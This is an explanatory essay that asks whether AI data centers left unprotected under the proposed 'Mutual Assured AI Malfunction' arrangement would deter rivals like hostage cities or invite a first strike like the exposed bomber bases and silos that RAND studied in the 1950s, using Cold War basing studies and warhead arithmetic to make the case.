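# Exposed AI data centers: hostages that deter, or targets that invite a first strike?

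## What does it mean to leave AI data centers exposed by agreement?

An AI data center is a building, or a campus of buildings, full of specialized chips on which companies train and run artificial intelligence models. People in the field call the chips, and the buildings and power supplies that keep them running, compute. Since 2025 some writers on strategy have proposed that rival powers, in practice the United States and China, leave their AI compute open to attack by each other. Neither would bury its data centers, conceal them or surround them with missile defenses. Each would then know that if it tried to gain decisive superiority in AI, the other could destroy the compute it was relying on, and the hope is that neither would try. Such an understanding can be called "agreed exposure," whether the two governments sign it or merely observe it.

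The idea comes from nuclear strategy. Many American strategists of the Cold War came to think that exposed cities helped keep the peace, because a government whose own cities could be destroyed in retaliation would not dare to attack. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 partly reflected this thinking by limiting American and Soviet defenses against missiles. But analysts at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that worked for the US Air Force, had warned in the 1950s that exposed bomber bases tempted an enemy to strike, since an enemy who destroyed the bombers on the ground might escape retaliation. Strategists judged exposure differently for cities and bombers, although both were valuable and within reach of enemy weapons.

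The difference was in what the attacker gained. Burning a city leaves the victim's weapons intact and gives its government strong reason to use them. Destroying bombers removes weapons that would otherwise have hit the attacker. A hostage, in this sense, is an asset its owner would hate to lose but whose destruction gives the attacker no advantage. A first-strike target is an asset whose destruction leaves the attacker safer or stronger, which creates an incentive to strike first. Whether agreed exposure would ease or worsen the rivalry over AI depends largely on which of these a data center is.

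### The vocabulary of deterrence

The argument about data centers borrows nearly all its terms from the nuclear one, so they need fixing first.

Deterrence means keeping someone from acting by making them expect to lose by it. A shop can deter theft by punishment, prosecuting every thief, or by denial, chaining its coats to the rail so that a thief would leave with nothing. Nuclear deterrence works mostly by punishment. Anna Miskelley writes in American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk* that the weapons deter through the threat of retaliation, and that would-be aggressors think twice when they face national extinction.

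That threat does little to deter if the retaliator cannot survive the first strike. A second-strike force is the part of a state's arsenal that could survive an attack and hit back. The standard example is the missile submarine. The USS *George Washington* began patrolling with sixteen Polaris missiles in November 1960, and a Soviet strike on every American air base would have left it unharmed. Miskelley notes that an aggressor has more incentive to strike first if it concludes that the defender has no such force. When both sides have one, and each can destroy the other's society even after a surprise attack, the condition is called mutual assured destruction, or MAD.

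Strategists also sort attacks by their targets. Counterforce attacks aim at what the enemy can fight with, such as missiles, airfields or submarines in port, while countervalue attacks aim at what he values, such as cities. The German air force did both in 1940, concentrating on the Royal Air Force's airfields and radar stations in August and turning to London in September. Many historians think the switch gave British fighter squadrons time to recover, which shows the military drawback of hurting the enemy badly but leaving him able to fight.

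Rulers used hostages to secure agreements long before AI data centers existed. In 1526 King Francis I of France, then a prisoner of the emperor Charles V, won his release by signing a treaty and sending two of his sons to Spain as security. Killing the boys would have given Charles no military advantage. They were useful to him only because their father wanted them back. Francis still broke the treaty within months, and the boys stayed in Spain until 1530. A hostage gives a party more to lose by breaking an agreement, but doesn't guarantee that the party will keep it.

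Crisis stability is the condition in which neither side, even in a crisis, expects to gain by attacking first. It was missing in July 1914. The German war plan depended on beating France before Russia finished mobilizing, so each day of Russian preparation made waiting more dangerous for Berlin. Miskelley separates crisis stability from arms-race stability, which fails when one side's new weapon or defense makes the other feel less secure and build more in response. Her example is the British dreadnought, the battleship of the 1900s that set off an intense naval race with Germany. Advocates of agreed exposure want it to provide both kinds of stability, by stopping a race for AI dominance without giving anyone a reason to attack.

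Last, a first strike can be preemptive or preventive. A preemptive strike hits an enemy who seems about to attack, while a preventive strike hits one who is no immediate danger but will be stronger later. A textbook case of preemption is Israel's destruction of the Egyptian air force on the ground in June 1967, while Egyptian troops massed in Sinai, though historians still argue over whether Egypt meant to attack. A textbook case of prevention is Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981, when the reactor was not yet running and had produced no weapon.

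### What an AI data center is and why it is hard to hide

Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a public database of AI data centers, treats nearby buildings, usually less than 10 km apart, as one data center if they have the same owner or operator and run hardware made for AI. These sites are used for two rather different kinds of work.

The first is training, which is how a developer makes a model. The chips process an enormous amount of data and gradually adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights. Thousands of chips share the job and must keep pooling their results, so they work like one very large machine and need to sit close together. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, published in November 2025, describes a standard Nvidia rack that holds 72 chips in a cabinet a little over two meters tall and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times what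 a rack in an ordinary data center uses. Operators cool such racks with liquid and must release the heat outdoors.

Access to electricity is the main factor in where AI data centers are built. Epoch AI expected American AI data centers to need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. Thirty gigawatts is about 5 percent of US generating capacity and 2.5 percent of China's, but half of France's and 90 percent of Britain's. This is the main reason "rival powers" in AI means the United States and China. Within a country, companies build where they can get a gigawatt to a single site quickly, which in the United States has meant Texas, the Midwest and the South.

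A developer could in principle split one training run among several distant sites to use spare electricity wherever it was available. But links between sites add points of failure, and each new location needs its own permits. Epoch AI's best guess in 2025 was that single-site training would remain the norm for the next two years, because the largest sites were growing fast enough to hold the largest runs, though it said this was far from clear. The guess matters a good deal to everything that follows, because a training run spread over twenty sites would be much harder to threaten.

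The largest site in Epoch AI's database in late November 2026 is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Its computing hardware can draw 1,246 megawatts, while the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Epoch AI cautions there that its estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth only about 80 percent of the time, and that capacity is not the same as actual use. Colossus 2 has computing power equal to roughly 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, the usual unit of comparison. The record for a single site was 100,000 in September 2024 and has doubled about every seven months since then, by Epoch AI's estimate.

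A saboteur would notice how much capacity is concentrated in a few sites. The five sites with the most power capacity in the database total about 4,400 megawatts, more than a quarter of the total for all 99 it covers, though its coverage is incomplete and misses many small facilities. The concentration is also uneven between the two rivals. Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page. If both governments agreed to leave their largest sites exposed, they would not be risking the same amount of computing capacity.

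Neither side can easily hide its data centers. The cooling equipment must stand outside, where rows of giant chillers are easy to see from orbit. Epoch AI finds sites using satellite images, permits and company announcements. When it does not know how many chips a site holds, it sometimes estimates the site's electrical capacity from the cooling equipment in the images. An intelligence agency can surely do better than a small research institute using commercial images. Thousands of construction workers from many firms also pass through each site, and no one can vet them all thoroughly. Epoch AI concludes that the popular comparison between AI development and the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime program that built the atomic bomb, is a poor one when it comes to secrecy.

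The second kind of work is inference, which means running a finished model to answer users' questions, write code and so on. EdgeCore, a data center company, says inference uses smaller sets of chips than the many thousands linked in a training cluster, and that these chips need to be near customers. Epoch AI disagrees about the location, at least for language models. A signal takes about 50 milliseconds to go from Texas to Tokyo, while a model may need ten seconds to write a thousand-word answer, so users would hardly notice the added delay. Either way, a company can spread inference over many places, or run it from far away, much more easily than it can spread out a training run.

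An attacker would therefore want to know which kind of work a site is doing, but this is hard to tell from outside the building. The same campus can train one model, serve another and rent out its remaining capacity. Epoch AI acknowledges that it is often unsure who is using the chips once a site is complete.

### What Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed

The present debate began with a proposal in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI and is now chief AI officer at Meta. They used "superintelligence" to mean AI far better than people at nearly every kind of mental work.

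Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a state that built such a system before anyone else might gain a lasting monopoly of power, or might lose control of the system and harm everyone, rivals included. A rival therefore has reason to fear the project whether it succeeds or fails, and cannot be expected to leave it alone. It also has the means to interfere, since a frontier AI project depends on large, delicate and conspicuous installations. They conclude that a government that understands this will not openly try to gain dominance, because it expects rivals to wreck the attempt before it is finished. They named this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in a deliberate echo of MAD, and thought the world was already close to it. In their view, the exposure already exists, and governments should preserve it and make it safe to live with.

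The threat has steps, and the three set them out as an escalation ladder, a list of hostile acts in order of gravity:

1. Espionage. Intelligence agencies find out what the rival is building and how far along it is.
2. Covert sabotage. Insiders tamper with the training data or the weights, or hackers quietly degrade a training run so that the finished model disappoints. The precedent is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges.
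3. Open cyberattack. The attacker goes after the cooling systems or the nearby power plants and no longer minds if the victim notices.
4. Physical attack on the data centers. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang thought that leaders might contemplate this if the lower steps failed, though they considered it probably unnecessary.
5. Wider hostilities, in which the attacker threatens things that have nothing to do with AI.

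MAIM is less like MAD than the name suggests. Under MAD, a state that attacks will lose its cities in return, whereas under MAIM, a state that races will lose the thing it was racing to build. This is closer to deterrence by denial than to deterrence by punishment. The threat is also preventive in the sense given above, and the 2025 paper that proposed MAIM used that word for it. The usage has since slipped. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics of that paper, describes states threatening to sabotage "preemptively" any AI project that they saw as an imminent threat to their survival. The change is understandable, because a rival about to gain an unanswerable advantage is a sort of imminent danger even if it has no plan to attack anyone. But a training run is not an army massing on the border, and the more the threat resembles Osirak, the harder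 it becomes to say when to act.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang did not expect this arrangement to stay stable on its own, so they proposed ways to support it. In their view, governments should make the escalation ladder known in advance, so that neither side mistakes a small act of sabotage for the start of a war. They should build large data centers far from cities, as the superpowers did with missile silos, so that an attack would not endanger the residents. They should also allow some transparency about what the sites are doing, for instance through inspections, so that a nervous rival does not destroy a facility that only runs a consumer chatbot.

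States should also commit not to fortify their data centers, which is what makes the exposure agreed. If one state could harden its data centers until sabotage no longer worked, it could race without fear, and its rival might feel obliged to attack before the work was finished. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang cited the ABM Treaty, under which the superpowers gave up trying to shield their countries from missiles, and suggested similar formal understandings for data centers. Whether anyone could effectively shield a gigawatt site and whether remote siting is wise are separate questions.

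Under agreed exposure, security at the leading AI projects would have to be strong enough to keep terrorists and criminals from stealing the models, yet weak enough for a rival government to observe and sabotage the projects, as Barnett and Scher (2025) explain in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. That range is narrow, and nobody has yet described how a company would aim for it. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favors an international halt to frontier AI development. They treat a "Threat of Sabotage" world, much like MAIM, as one of four possible futures, and they rate the risk of war in it as high. They think visibility and the potential for sabotage are both probably high today, because frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but they warn that this could change.

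As of December 2026 this remains a proposal, and no two governments have announced an agreement to leave each other's data centers unprotected. Washington and Beijing have agreed to far less on AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that in September 2026 they agreed to hold what the White House calls a Super Intelligence Dialogue, with a meeting due by November ("super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI). The official wording from both capitals, reproduced in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), covers an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a communication channel for AI incidents, but not data centers.

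Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese state news agency saying something broadly similar. No written statement from the talks includes the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, which also quotes Trump's opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. An incident channel might someday help two governments tell an accident from sabotage, but that is far less than a promise not to fortify data centers.

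### One proposal, two precedents

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang borrowed two ideas from nuclear strategy, each of which makes sense by itself. Their ban on fortifying data centers comes from the practice of leaving cities undefended, which was supposed to keep both sides afraid of war. Their advice on where to build data centers comes from the practice of putting missile silos in empty country, which was supposed to keep a war, if it came, away from the cities.

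The Cold War superpowers, however, did not apply both rules to the same object. Their cities were undefended, and were hostages because they were full of people. Their silos were far from population centers, but were buried under heavy concrete so that a first strike would not be worthwhile. A data center under the MAIM plan would be as remote as a silo and as unprotected as a city. The closest nuclear precedent for a target that is remote, unprotected and valuable is a bomber parked on an open airfield, an arrangement that alarmed RAND.

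## Why did exposed bomber bases and missile silos seem to invite attack?

RAND's alarm about bombers on open airfields grew out of a routine inquiry. In the summer of 1951, the US Air Force staff asked RAND for help in choosing overseas bases, and the work went to Albert Wohlstetter, a mathematical logician who had recently joined. The problem seemed to be about costs, since a base near the Soviet Union saves fuel and flying time but is expensive to build and supply. Wohlstetter and his colleagues studied how distance affected costs in detail, but they eventually argued that the Air Force would probably lose most of its bombers on the ground if it fought as planned.

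### From the cost of bases to the survival of bombers

The Air Force's plan for 1956 depended on the B-47, a medium jet bomber that could attack a target 1,750 nautical miles away and return without refueling. The Air Force expected to have about 1,600 B-47s, including reconnaissance versions, along with some 300 older B-36s and the first B-52s. In peacetime, most of the force would be spread across 30 bases in the United States, 3,300 to more than 6,000 nautical miles from targets in the Soviet industrial heartland. When war came, nearly all the medium bombers would move to about 70 overseas bases. Roughly half were operating bases, where the aircraft would stay between missions, and the rest were staging bases for stops on the way.

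Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues (1954), in *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases*, judged bases by four distances: to their targets, to the best places for entering Soviet air defenses, to their source of supply, and to the airfields from which Soviet bombers could attack them. The first distance favors bases as close to the Soviet Union as possible, and the second favors bases scattered around its edges. Supply favors bases in the United States, since keeping a bomber wing overseas cost over 50 percent more, though how far overseas made little difference. The fourth distance conflicts with the first, because moving a base closer to its targets also makes it easier for Soviet bombers to attack.

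They then compared four ways of basing the same B-47s in wartime:

1. On operating bases overseas, close to the Soviet Union.
2. On operating bases overseas, but farther back.
3. At home, with tanker aircraft refueling them in the air.
4. At home, with stops at overseas bases for fuel.

Refueling bombers in the air cost much more than refueling them on the ground. Using tankers to extend the B-47's reach to 5,200 nautical miles made the system ten times as expensive, while a ground refueling base added only about 15 percent to the three-year cost of a bomber wing. Leaving aside Soviet attacks on the bases, a campaign to destroy 80 percent of a set of Soviet industrial targets cost more than three times as much with air refueling as with ground refueling. The Air Force's plan to move bombers to forward bases would have been reasonable if those bases had been safe from attack.

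Wohlstetter and colleagues estimated, however, that a single high-altitude Soviet raid with 120 atomic bombs, about four for each base in the United States, could destroy 75 to 85 percent of the medium bombers on the ground. If crews had enough warning to fly the aircraft away, the loss would be under 20 percent. Overseas there would seldom be enough warning. Five-sixths of the planned bases there lay within 100 miles of the sea, radar cover was thin, and a small number of bombs would destroy most of the bombers that had survived at home. Moving the bases farther back did not fix this. Distance reduces how often an enemy can return, which mattered a great deal in the bombing campaigns of the Second World War, but one atomic bomb is enough to destroy a field of parked aircraft. Intermediate bases were the worst of the four basing options, since the Air Force would pay for the tankers and still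 lose the bombers.

Home basing with refueling stops won because an attacker would seldom find anything worth bombing. A B-47 needed only two or three hours on the ground at a base near Soviet territory. The planners could build more refueling bases than they needed, use them irregularly, and park dummy B-47s on the empty ones. An enemy could still bomb such a base, but on most days he would destroy only a runway and some fuel.

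The arrangement also depended much less on guesses about Soviet strength. When the team raised the assumed attack from 30 bombs of 100 kilotons to 120, the cost of relying on overseas operating bases rose to match that of the air-refueled force, while the cost of the ground-refueled system changed relatively little. The Americans knew little about the size of the Soviet stockpile, so this may have been the strongest argument for the refueling bases.

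### What a sensible attacker could do

The Air Force had begun to move toward refueling bases by early 1954. RAND's next study, *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956), examined the bases at home, which were supposed to be safe. Engineers, meteorologists and Air Force officers worked through Soviet attacks on maps, trying different routes, altitudes and winds. They thought earlier war games had been misleading because the Soviet bombers in them flew straight into American radar. RAND quoted a British admiral at Gallipoli, who said of his soldiers that "they always go for the thickest place in the fence," and it advised against counting on Soviet bombers to do the same.

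The results were bleak for the Strategic Air Command, or SAC, which ran the bomber force.

| Attack studied | Soviet force | Estimated effect on the American force |
|---|---|---|
| 1956, at low altitude around the radars | 148 bombers | 95 percent of aircraft lost |
| 1956, bombers slipping in singly | 56 bombers | 86 percent of bombers damaged or destroyed |
| 1956, straightforward mass raid | 300 bombers | 37 percent get away, hardly any ready to fight |
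| 1961, bombers flying around the northern radar line | 300 bombers | a little over 30 percent survive if none are on alert |
| 1961, missiles against a force partly on 15-minute alert | 250 missiles | about 70 percent of bombers and tankers damaged |

The most instructive raid RAND modeled used 56 Soviet aircraft. SAC's bombers sat on only 29 bases in the United States, and a single Soviet aircraft over a base could destroy 65 on the ground. American radar faced mainly north. In RAND's scenario, two Soviet bombers attacked each base, nearly all of them flying alone and in darkness, with some approaching across the Gulf of Mexico. RAND estimated that only one unidentified aircraft would be detected early enough to give useful warning, and no commander would launch the force because of a single radar contact.

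Aircraft that survived a first strike could also be unready to fight. In one scenario set in 1961, 500 Soviet bombers came by the direct route and the northern radars gave more than four hours of warning. Most American aircraft survived the first wave, but without an alert only 12 percent took off ready for combat. The others lacked crews, fuel or bombs, and a second wave could catch them at whatever airfield they had reached.

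RAND recommended about fifty measures, in four groups. The first would force an attacker to send a bigger and more noticeable raid, chiefly by putting aircraft in blast shelters. The second would improve warning by extending the radars to the south, moving bomber units away from the coasts, and installing sensors to alert every base as soon as a bomb went off at any of them. The third would speed up the response by keeping crews on alert and letting bombers take off on doubtful warning under a "fail-safe" rule, which required them to turn back at a set point unless ordered to continue. The fourth would let scattered aircraft refuel, rearm and regroup at other airfields. The measures would cost $3.4 billion over six years, about 5 percent of the nearly $70 billion the government already planned to spend on SAC and its defense.

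RAND also calculated that spending the same money on more aircraft would buy 90 more B-52s and 60 more tankers, and would raise the number of places a Soviet missile force had to hit from 55 to 61. After a joint attack by missiles and bombers, this larger force would destroy about 8 percent of its urban targets in the Soviet Union if none of it was on alert. The protected force would destroy 85 percent. These were model results from people with a program to recommend, but moderate errors wouldn't close so wide a gap.

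### Why a bigger force could be more tempting

A 1956 RAND study concluded that if the United States had a large but unprotected bomber force, the enemy could "win if and only if he struck first." A Soviet first strike would leave few American bombers to retaliate, while waiting would leave the Soviet Union under threat of an attack that could ruin it at a time of Washington's choosing.

The "if" refers to the opportunity that parked bombers offer an enemy, and the "only if" refers to the fear they cause, since waiting would leave the Americans free to strike first. Even a government that much preferred peace might attack, because it could not be sure that the other side would wait. Buying more bombers and parking them on the same fields makes both problems worse, because the enemy then has more to fear and can destroy more with each bomb. This is why RAND called it wrong to suppose that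 a larger or better force deters by itself.

Wohlstetter and Hoffman (1954) had already applied the argument to the American side in an internal memorandum, *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960*. They estimated that about 150 Soviet intercontinental missiles could destroy over 80 percent of SAC's bombers. They expected such a vulnerable force to make the Americans "trigger happy" and the Russians equally so, since either side could defend itself only by shooting first. "A vulnerable SAC is an urgent invitation," they wrote. If SAC could survive an attack, neither side would have that reason to shoot first.

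Some people drew the opposite lesson and wanted the United States to strike before its bombers became too vulnerable. RAND replied, in part, that the American government would need time and consultation to make so large a decision, and that the secret might leak. Even a preventive war would need a protected force, to discourage the enemy from attacking while the Americans prepared. RAND accepted that the Soviet Union could protect its bombers too, and that the United States could not then disarm it. It regarded protection as the most important source of stability.

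RAND's precedent for a government gambling on such an attack was Pearl Harbor, which was still a fresh memory. From the spring of 1940, President Roosevelt had kept the Pacific Fleet in Hawaii, partly to discourage Japan from expanding into Southeast Asia. Its commander, Admiral James Richardson, doubted that the move would impress Tokyo and lost his post. On November 26, 1941, officers at an American Army staff conference thought an attack improbable because "the hazards would be too great for the Japanese," as RAND quoted the record. They were thinking of the strong American air and submarine forces beside Japan's supply lines. Japanese planners had been arguing since April over whether the odds of success at Pearl Harbor were 60 to 40 or 40 to 60. Most believed the lower odds, but Japan attacked anyway. Within hours its aircraft also destroyed about half of the American heavy bombers in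 the Philippines, most of them on the ground.

The fleet was a deterrent that became a target, and so were the bombers in the Philippines. But the precedent doesn't fit RAND's formula perfectly. Japan did not disarm the United States, whose aircraft carriers were at sea, and Japan lost the war. It attacked because it expected to gain time, and because the alternative was to give up its conquests under an oil embargo. RAND took this seriously, and wanted surprise attack to look worse to Soviet leaders than almost anything else they might face, including defeat in a smaller war. A deterrent can fail even if the attacker expects to suffer, if he expects to suffer more by holding back.

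### The argument over the "balance of terror"

The RAND studies were secret, but Wohlstetter made the case publicly in "The Delicate Balance of Terror," which RAND issued in a longer version in November 1958 and *Foreign Affairs* published in January 1959. He disputed the common assumption that general war was close to impossible once both sides had hydrogen bombs. He argued that a force also had to survive an attack, receive the order to retaliate, have enough fuel to reach the enemy, get through the enemy's air defenses and destroy targets that might be sheltered. A force that failed at any one of these would not deter.

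The essay was skeptical of the Thor and Jupiter missiles that Washington was then sending to Europe, which stood in the open at fixed sites, a few minutes' flight from Soviet launchers. Major General Dale O. Smith, who commanded an air division on Okinawa, defended overseas missile bases in *Air Force* magazine, arguing that they put an attacker in a dilemma. If the Soviet Union bombed the overseas bases first, the bases in the United States would have warning. If it timed every missile to land at once, it would have to launch the long-range ones early, and Okinawa could fire back before the missiles aimed at Okinawa had left the ground.

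Wohlstetter (1960), in *On the Value of Overseas Bases*, worked out how little time the United States would have to respond to a Soviet attack. A Soviet missile on a flat path from Vladivostok to San Francisco would take about 24 minutes, and radar in Alaska might see it after 11. That would leave three minutes before the Soviet Union had to launch at Okinawa. In those three minutes, the Americans would have to recognize the attack, decide to retaliate, pass on the order, ready their own missiles, and get them to Vladivostok. The flight alone would take longer. The Soviet Union could also launch from somewhere nearer.

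They disagreed more deeply over whether to fire on radar evidence at all. A bomber can turn back, but a missile cannot, and Wohlstetter thought that no president should or would start a world war because of some marks on a screen. If so, missiles that could survive only by launching early could not be counted on to retaliate. They might still be useful for a first strike, and Moscow could see them as meant for one. Wohlstetter warned that soft, fixed missiles overseas might make the balance less stable unless the United States also had a strong second-strike force, though he called overseas bases indispensable, especially for limited wars. The Jupiter missiles in Turkey became a Soviet grievance in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and the United States removed them in 1963.

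Wohlstetter's other opponents were the advocates of minimum deterrence, who held that a few surviving weapons were enough. Five percent of SAC was still dozens of bombers, and McGeorge Bundy, who had been President Kennedy's national security adviser, later argued that no sane leader would trade even one of his cities for a strategic gain. RAND argued that most of the surviving bombers would have no bombs, no fuel or no crews, and that the rest would still have to get through Soviet air defenses. It doubted that they could do as much damage as the Soviet Union had suffered in the Second World War and recovered from within a few years. That is a fair point about industry, but a less convincing guide to what Soviet leaders, having lived through that war, would have been willing to risk again.

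### How accuracy undid the silo

Underground shelter was supposed to end the problem, and at first it did. The reason can be put in one formula. Analysts measure a missile's accuracy by its circular error probable, or CEP, the radius of the circle around the target inside which half the warheads will land. If R is the distance at which an explosion destroys the target, the chance that one warhead destroys it is

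P = 1 − 0.5^((R/CEP)²)

A warhead has a one-half chance of destroying its target when its destructive radius, R, equals its CEP, the radius within which half of the warheads aimed at a point land. Wohlstetter and Hoffman considered a half-megaton warhead with a CEP of three nautical miles, about 18,000 feet. Against a bomber in the open, R was about 17,400 feet and the chance was just under 50 percent. A moderately strong underground shelter cut R to about 3,600 feet and the chance to below 3 percent. Because the chance depends on the square of the ratio of R to the CEP, the shelter reduced it by a much larger factor than it reduced R.

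By RAND's figures for 1961, an attacker could destroy 80 percent of SAC's bombers with 250 missiles if they were unprotected, but would need 16,800 if they had strong shelters. The same study looked at the first 120 American intercontinental missiles, which the Air Force planned to group in three large complexes. In the open, 80 percent of them could be expected to be destroyed by 24 Soviet missiles. Strong shelters raised that number to 7,600. No country was going to build that many, so a missile in a silo seemed safe.

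The square also magnifies gains in accuracy. If the CEP in the same example shrinks from 18,000 feet to 1,800, or half the lethal radius, the chance of destroying the sheltered aircraft rises from under 3 percent to about 94. Guidance improved by roughly that much over the next two decades. Engineers could build stronger silos, but missile accuracy improved faster than silo strength.

Missiles carrying several warheads, each of which could go to a different target, also made things worse. The United States began to deploy them in 1970, and the Soviet Union followed a few years later. An attacker with single-warhead missiles had to use at least one for every missile he destroyed, but with several warheads on each, a few missiles could threaten many.

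### Illustration: ten warheads against five silos

Suppose the defender has five silos, each holding one missile with three warheads, for a total of 15 warheads. The attacker has ten warheads, each with an 80 percent chance of destroying a silo, and aims two at each silo. These figures are invented to show the method.

A silo survives only if both warheads fail, and the chance of that is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percent. On average, the attacker therefore uses ten warheads to destroy 4.8 of the five silos and the 14.4 warheads in them. The defender started with 15 warheads and has, on average, 0.6 left.

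Most of this result comes from the number of warheads on each missile, as the next table shows. The attack is the same in every row.

| Warheads on each of the five missiles | Warheads the attacker spends | Warheads destroyed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4.8 |
| 3 | 10 | 14.4 |
| 10 | 10 | 48 |

If each missile carries one warhead, an attacker uses up more missiles than he destroys. With two warheads on each missile he roughly breaks even, and with more than two he gains. With three, he would destroy 12 missiles for every ten he fired even if the blast and debris from the first warhead always ruined the second. Without that interference, he would still gain as long as each warhead had more than about a 42 percent chance of destroying its target.

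But the average hides an 18 percent chance that at least one missile survives, with three warheads that could each destroy a city. The arithmetic also assumes that the attacker's missiles fail independently. If they shared a guidance flaw, which nobody could have ruled out without firing them over the North Pole, they might all miss together. Above all, the table counts only silos. If the defender also has submarines at sea, an attacker that wins the exchange of warheads still faces retaliation.

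### The "window of vulnerability"

By the late 1970s some American strategists, notably Paul Nitze, believed that this calculation had turned against the United States. The country had 1,054 missile silos holding about 2,150 warheads. The Soviet Union had about 300 of its largest missile, the SS-18, which could carry up to ten warheads each, and several hundred other missiles with multiple warheads. Aiming two warheads at every American silo would take about 2,100, which the Soviet Union could spare. Ronald Reagan campaigned in 1980 on closing this "window of vulnerability."

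Under the illustration's assumptions, a strike on all the silos would have used about as many warheads as it destroyed, since almost half of the silos held missiles with a single warhead. A strike on only the 550 silos with three-warhead missiles would have used 1,100 warheads to destroy almost 1,600. But about half of the American strategic warheads were on submarines, and most of the submarines at sea would have survived. Nitze knew this, but he feared that the surviving submarine missiles were too inaccurate to hit Soviet silos. The president could then retaliate only against cities, and the Soviet Union would destroy American cities in return, so he might give in instead. In this scenario, the attack on the silos succeeded only because the hostage cities on both sides remained unharmed. A Soviet leader would have had to risk his country on an American president's restraint after fallout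 had killed millions of Americans.

The proposed remedy was the MX, a new missile with ten warheads, which needed a safe base. President Carter's plan in 1979 was to shuttle 200 of them among 4,600 shelters in Utah and Nevada, so that an attacker would have to hit all the shelters to be sure of hitting the missiles. The plan repeated the idea of Wohlstetter's empty refueling base on a huge scale, and many people in the two states hated it. Reagan dropped it in 1981. The next year he proposed packing 100 missiles into closely spaced silos, on the theory that the first Soviet warheads to explode would destroy those arriving behind them. Congress refused to pay for it.

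Reagan then appointed a commission under Brent Scowcroft, a retired Air Force general and former national security adviser, which reported in April 1983. The commission did not deny that the silos were vulnerable, but argued that it made no sense to judge them apart from the bombers and submarines. Its argument resembled General Smith's dilemma. If the Soviet Union launched everything at once, its submarine missiles would hit the bomber bases about fifteen minutes before its long-range missiles reached the silos, and the president could use those minutes to launch the silo missiles. If it timed everything to land together, the bombers would have enough warning to escape.

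This version is better than Smith's because the longer distances leave more time, and the evidence for launching would be nuclear explosions on American soil instead of a radar signal. It still relies on a president acting within fifteen minutes, which Wohlstetter would not have wanted to count on. The bombers are more likely to escape than the missiles are to be launched, because bombers can take off without committing anyone to war.

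The commission's recommendations conflicted. It advised putting 100 MX missiles into existing silos, where each would be the best target in the American arsenal, because two Soviet warheads could be expected to destroy 9.6 American ones. It also advised building a small missile with a single warhead, so that no silo would be worth attacking. The government eventually deployed 50 MX missiles and canceled the small one. But it later retired the MX, and by 2014 it had reduced its remaining land-based missiles to one warhead each.

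### Did exposure invite anything?

No surprise attack came, but that alone is weak evidence about whether the exposed bases and silos invited one. The United States may have fixed the weakness in time, the Soviet Union may never have had the means to attack, or its leaders may never have wanted to.

SAC fixed much of the problem. By 1960 it kept about a third of its bombers on 15-minute ground alert and had adopted the fail-safe procedure. Most of its medium bombers would fly from the United States, with only small detachments on alert overseas. The government also installed a network of bomb sensors much like the one RAND had proposed. SAC never built the bomber shelters that made up most of RAND's proposed budget. Instead, it kept some B-52s in the air for several years, an approach that RAND had examined in 1956 and judged ineffective for its cost. The new missiles went into silos and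 submarines. It is uncertain how much credit RAND deserves, because the Air Force was already changing its plans in 1954, and the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 frightened Washington more than any report did.

The Soviet threat was much smaller than it looked. RAND's hypothetical attacks for 1961 assumed up to 500 Soviet heavy bombers and at least 250 intercontinental missiles, at or below American intelligence estimates. The Soviet Union had between 100 and 150 heavy bombers around 1960. In September 1961 American intelligence cut its estimate of Soviet intercontinental missile launchers to between 10 and 25, and later accounts suggest that even this was too high. The 56-bomber raid of 1956 would probably have needed every modern heavy bomber the Soviet Union had. The larger raid that year was more plausible because two-thirds of its aircraft were Bulls, copies of the wartime American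 B-29. The Soviet Union had hundreds of Bulls, though most could have reached the United States only on a one-way flight.

RAND had said that it did not think an attack was imminent, and nothing that has since come out of Soviet archives suggests that Moscow was planning an unprovoked one, though Soviet officers did write in the mid-1950s about the need to forestall an enemy who was about to strike. The later window also seems to have been narrower than those who identified it thought. Pavel Podvig, a historian of Soviet nuclear forces, concluded in 2008 from the papers of a former Soviet official that Soviet missiles had been too inaccurate in those years to disarm the American silo force.

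The evidence suggests that exposed weapons give an enemy a reason to strike first if it can destroy nearly all of them and expects war anyway. The Soviet Union never clearly met the first condition. Israel met it in 1967, when many Egyptian aircraft were parked in the open, and its strike largely decided the war in a morning.

The best evidence that exposure affected people's thinking during the Cold War comes from the American side. Robert Sprague, an industrialist who helped lead a presidential study of the country's defenses, visited SAC in 1957 and found that its bombers could not have taken off in time to escape an attack. He later recalled General Curtis LeMay, who had built up the command, telling him that American aircraft were secretly watching Soviet airfields, and that if he saw the Russians massing their bombers he would destroy them before they left the ground. Sprague objected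 that this was not national policy, and LeMay answered that it was his policy. The story rests on Sprague's memory. If it is accurate, the parked bombers had made at least one American commander as trigger happy as Wohlstetter and Hoffman had predicted in 1954, though they had not tempted Moscow to attack.

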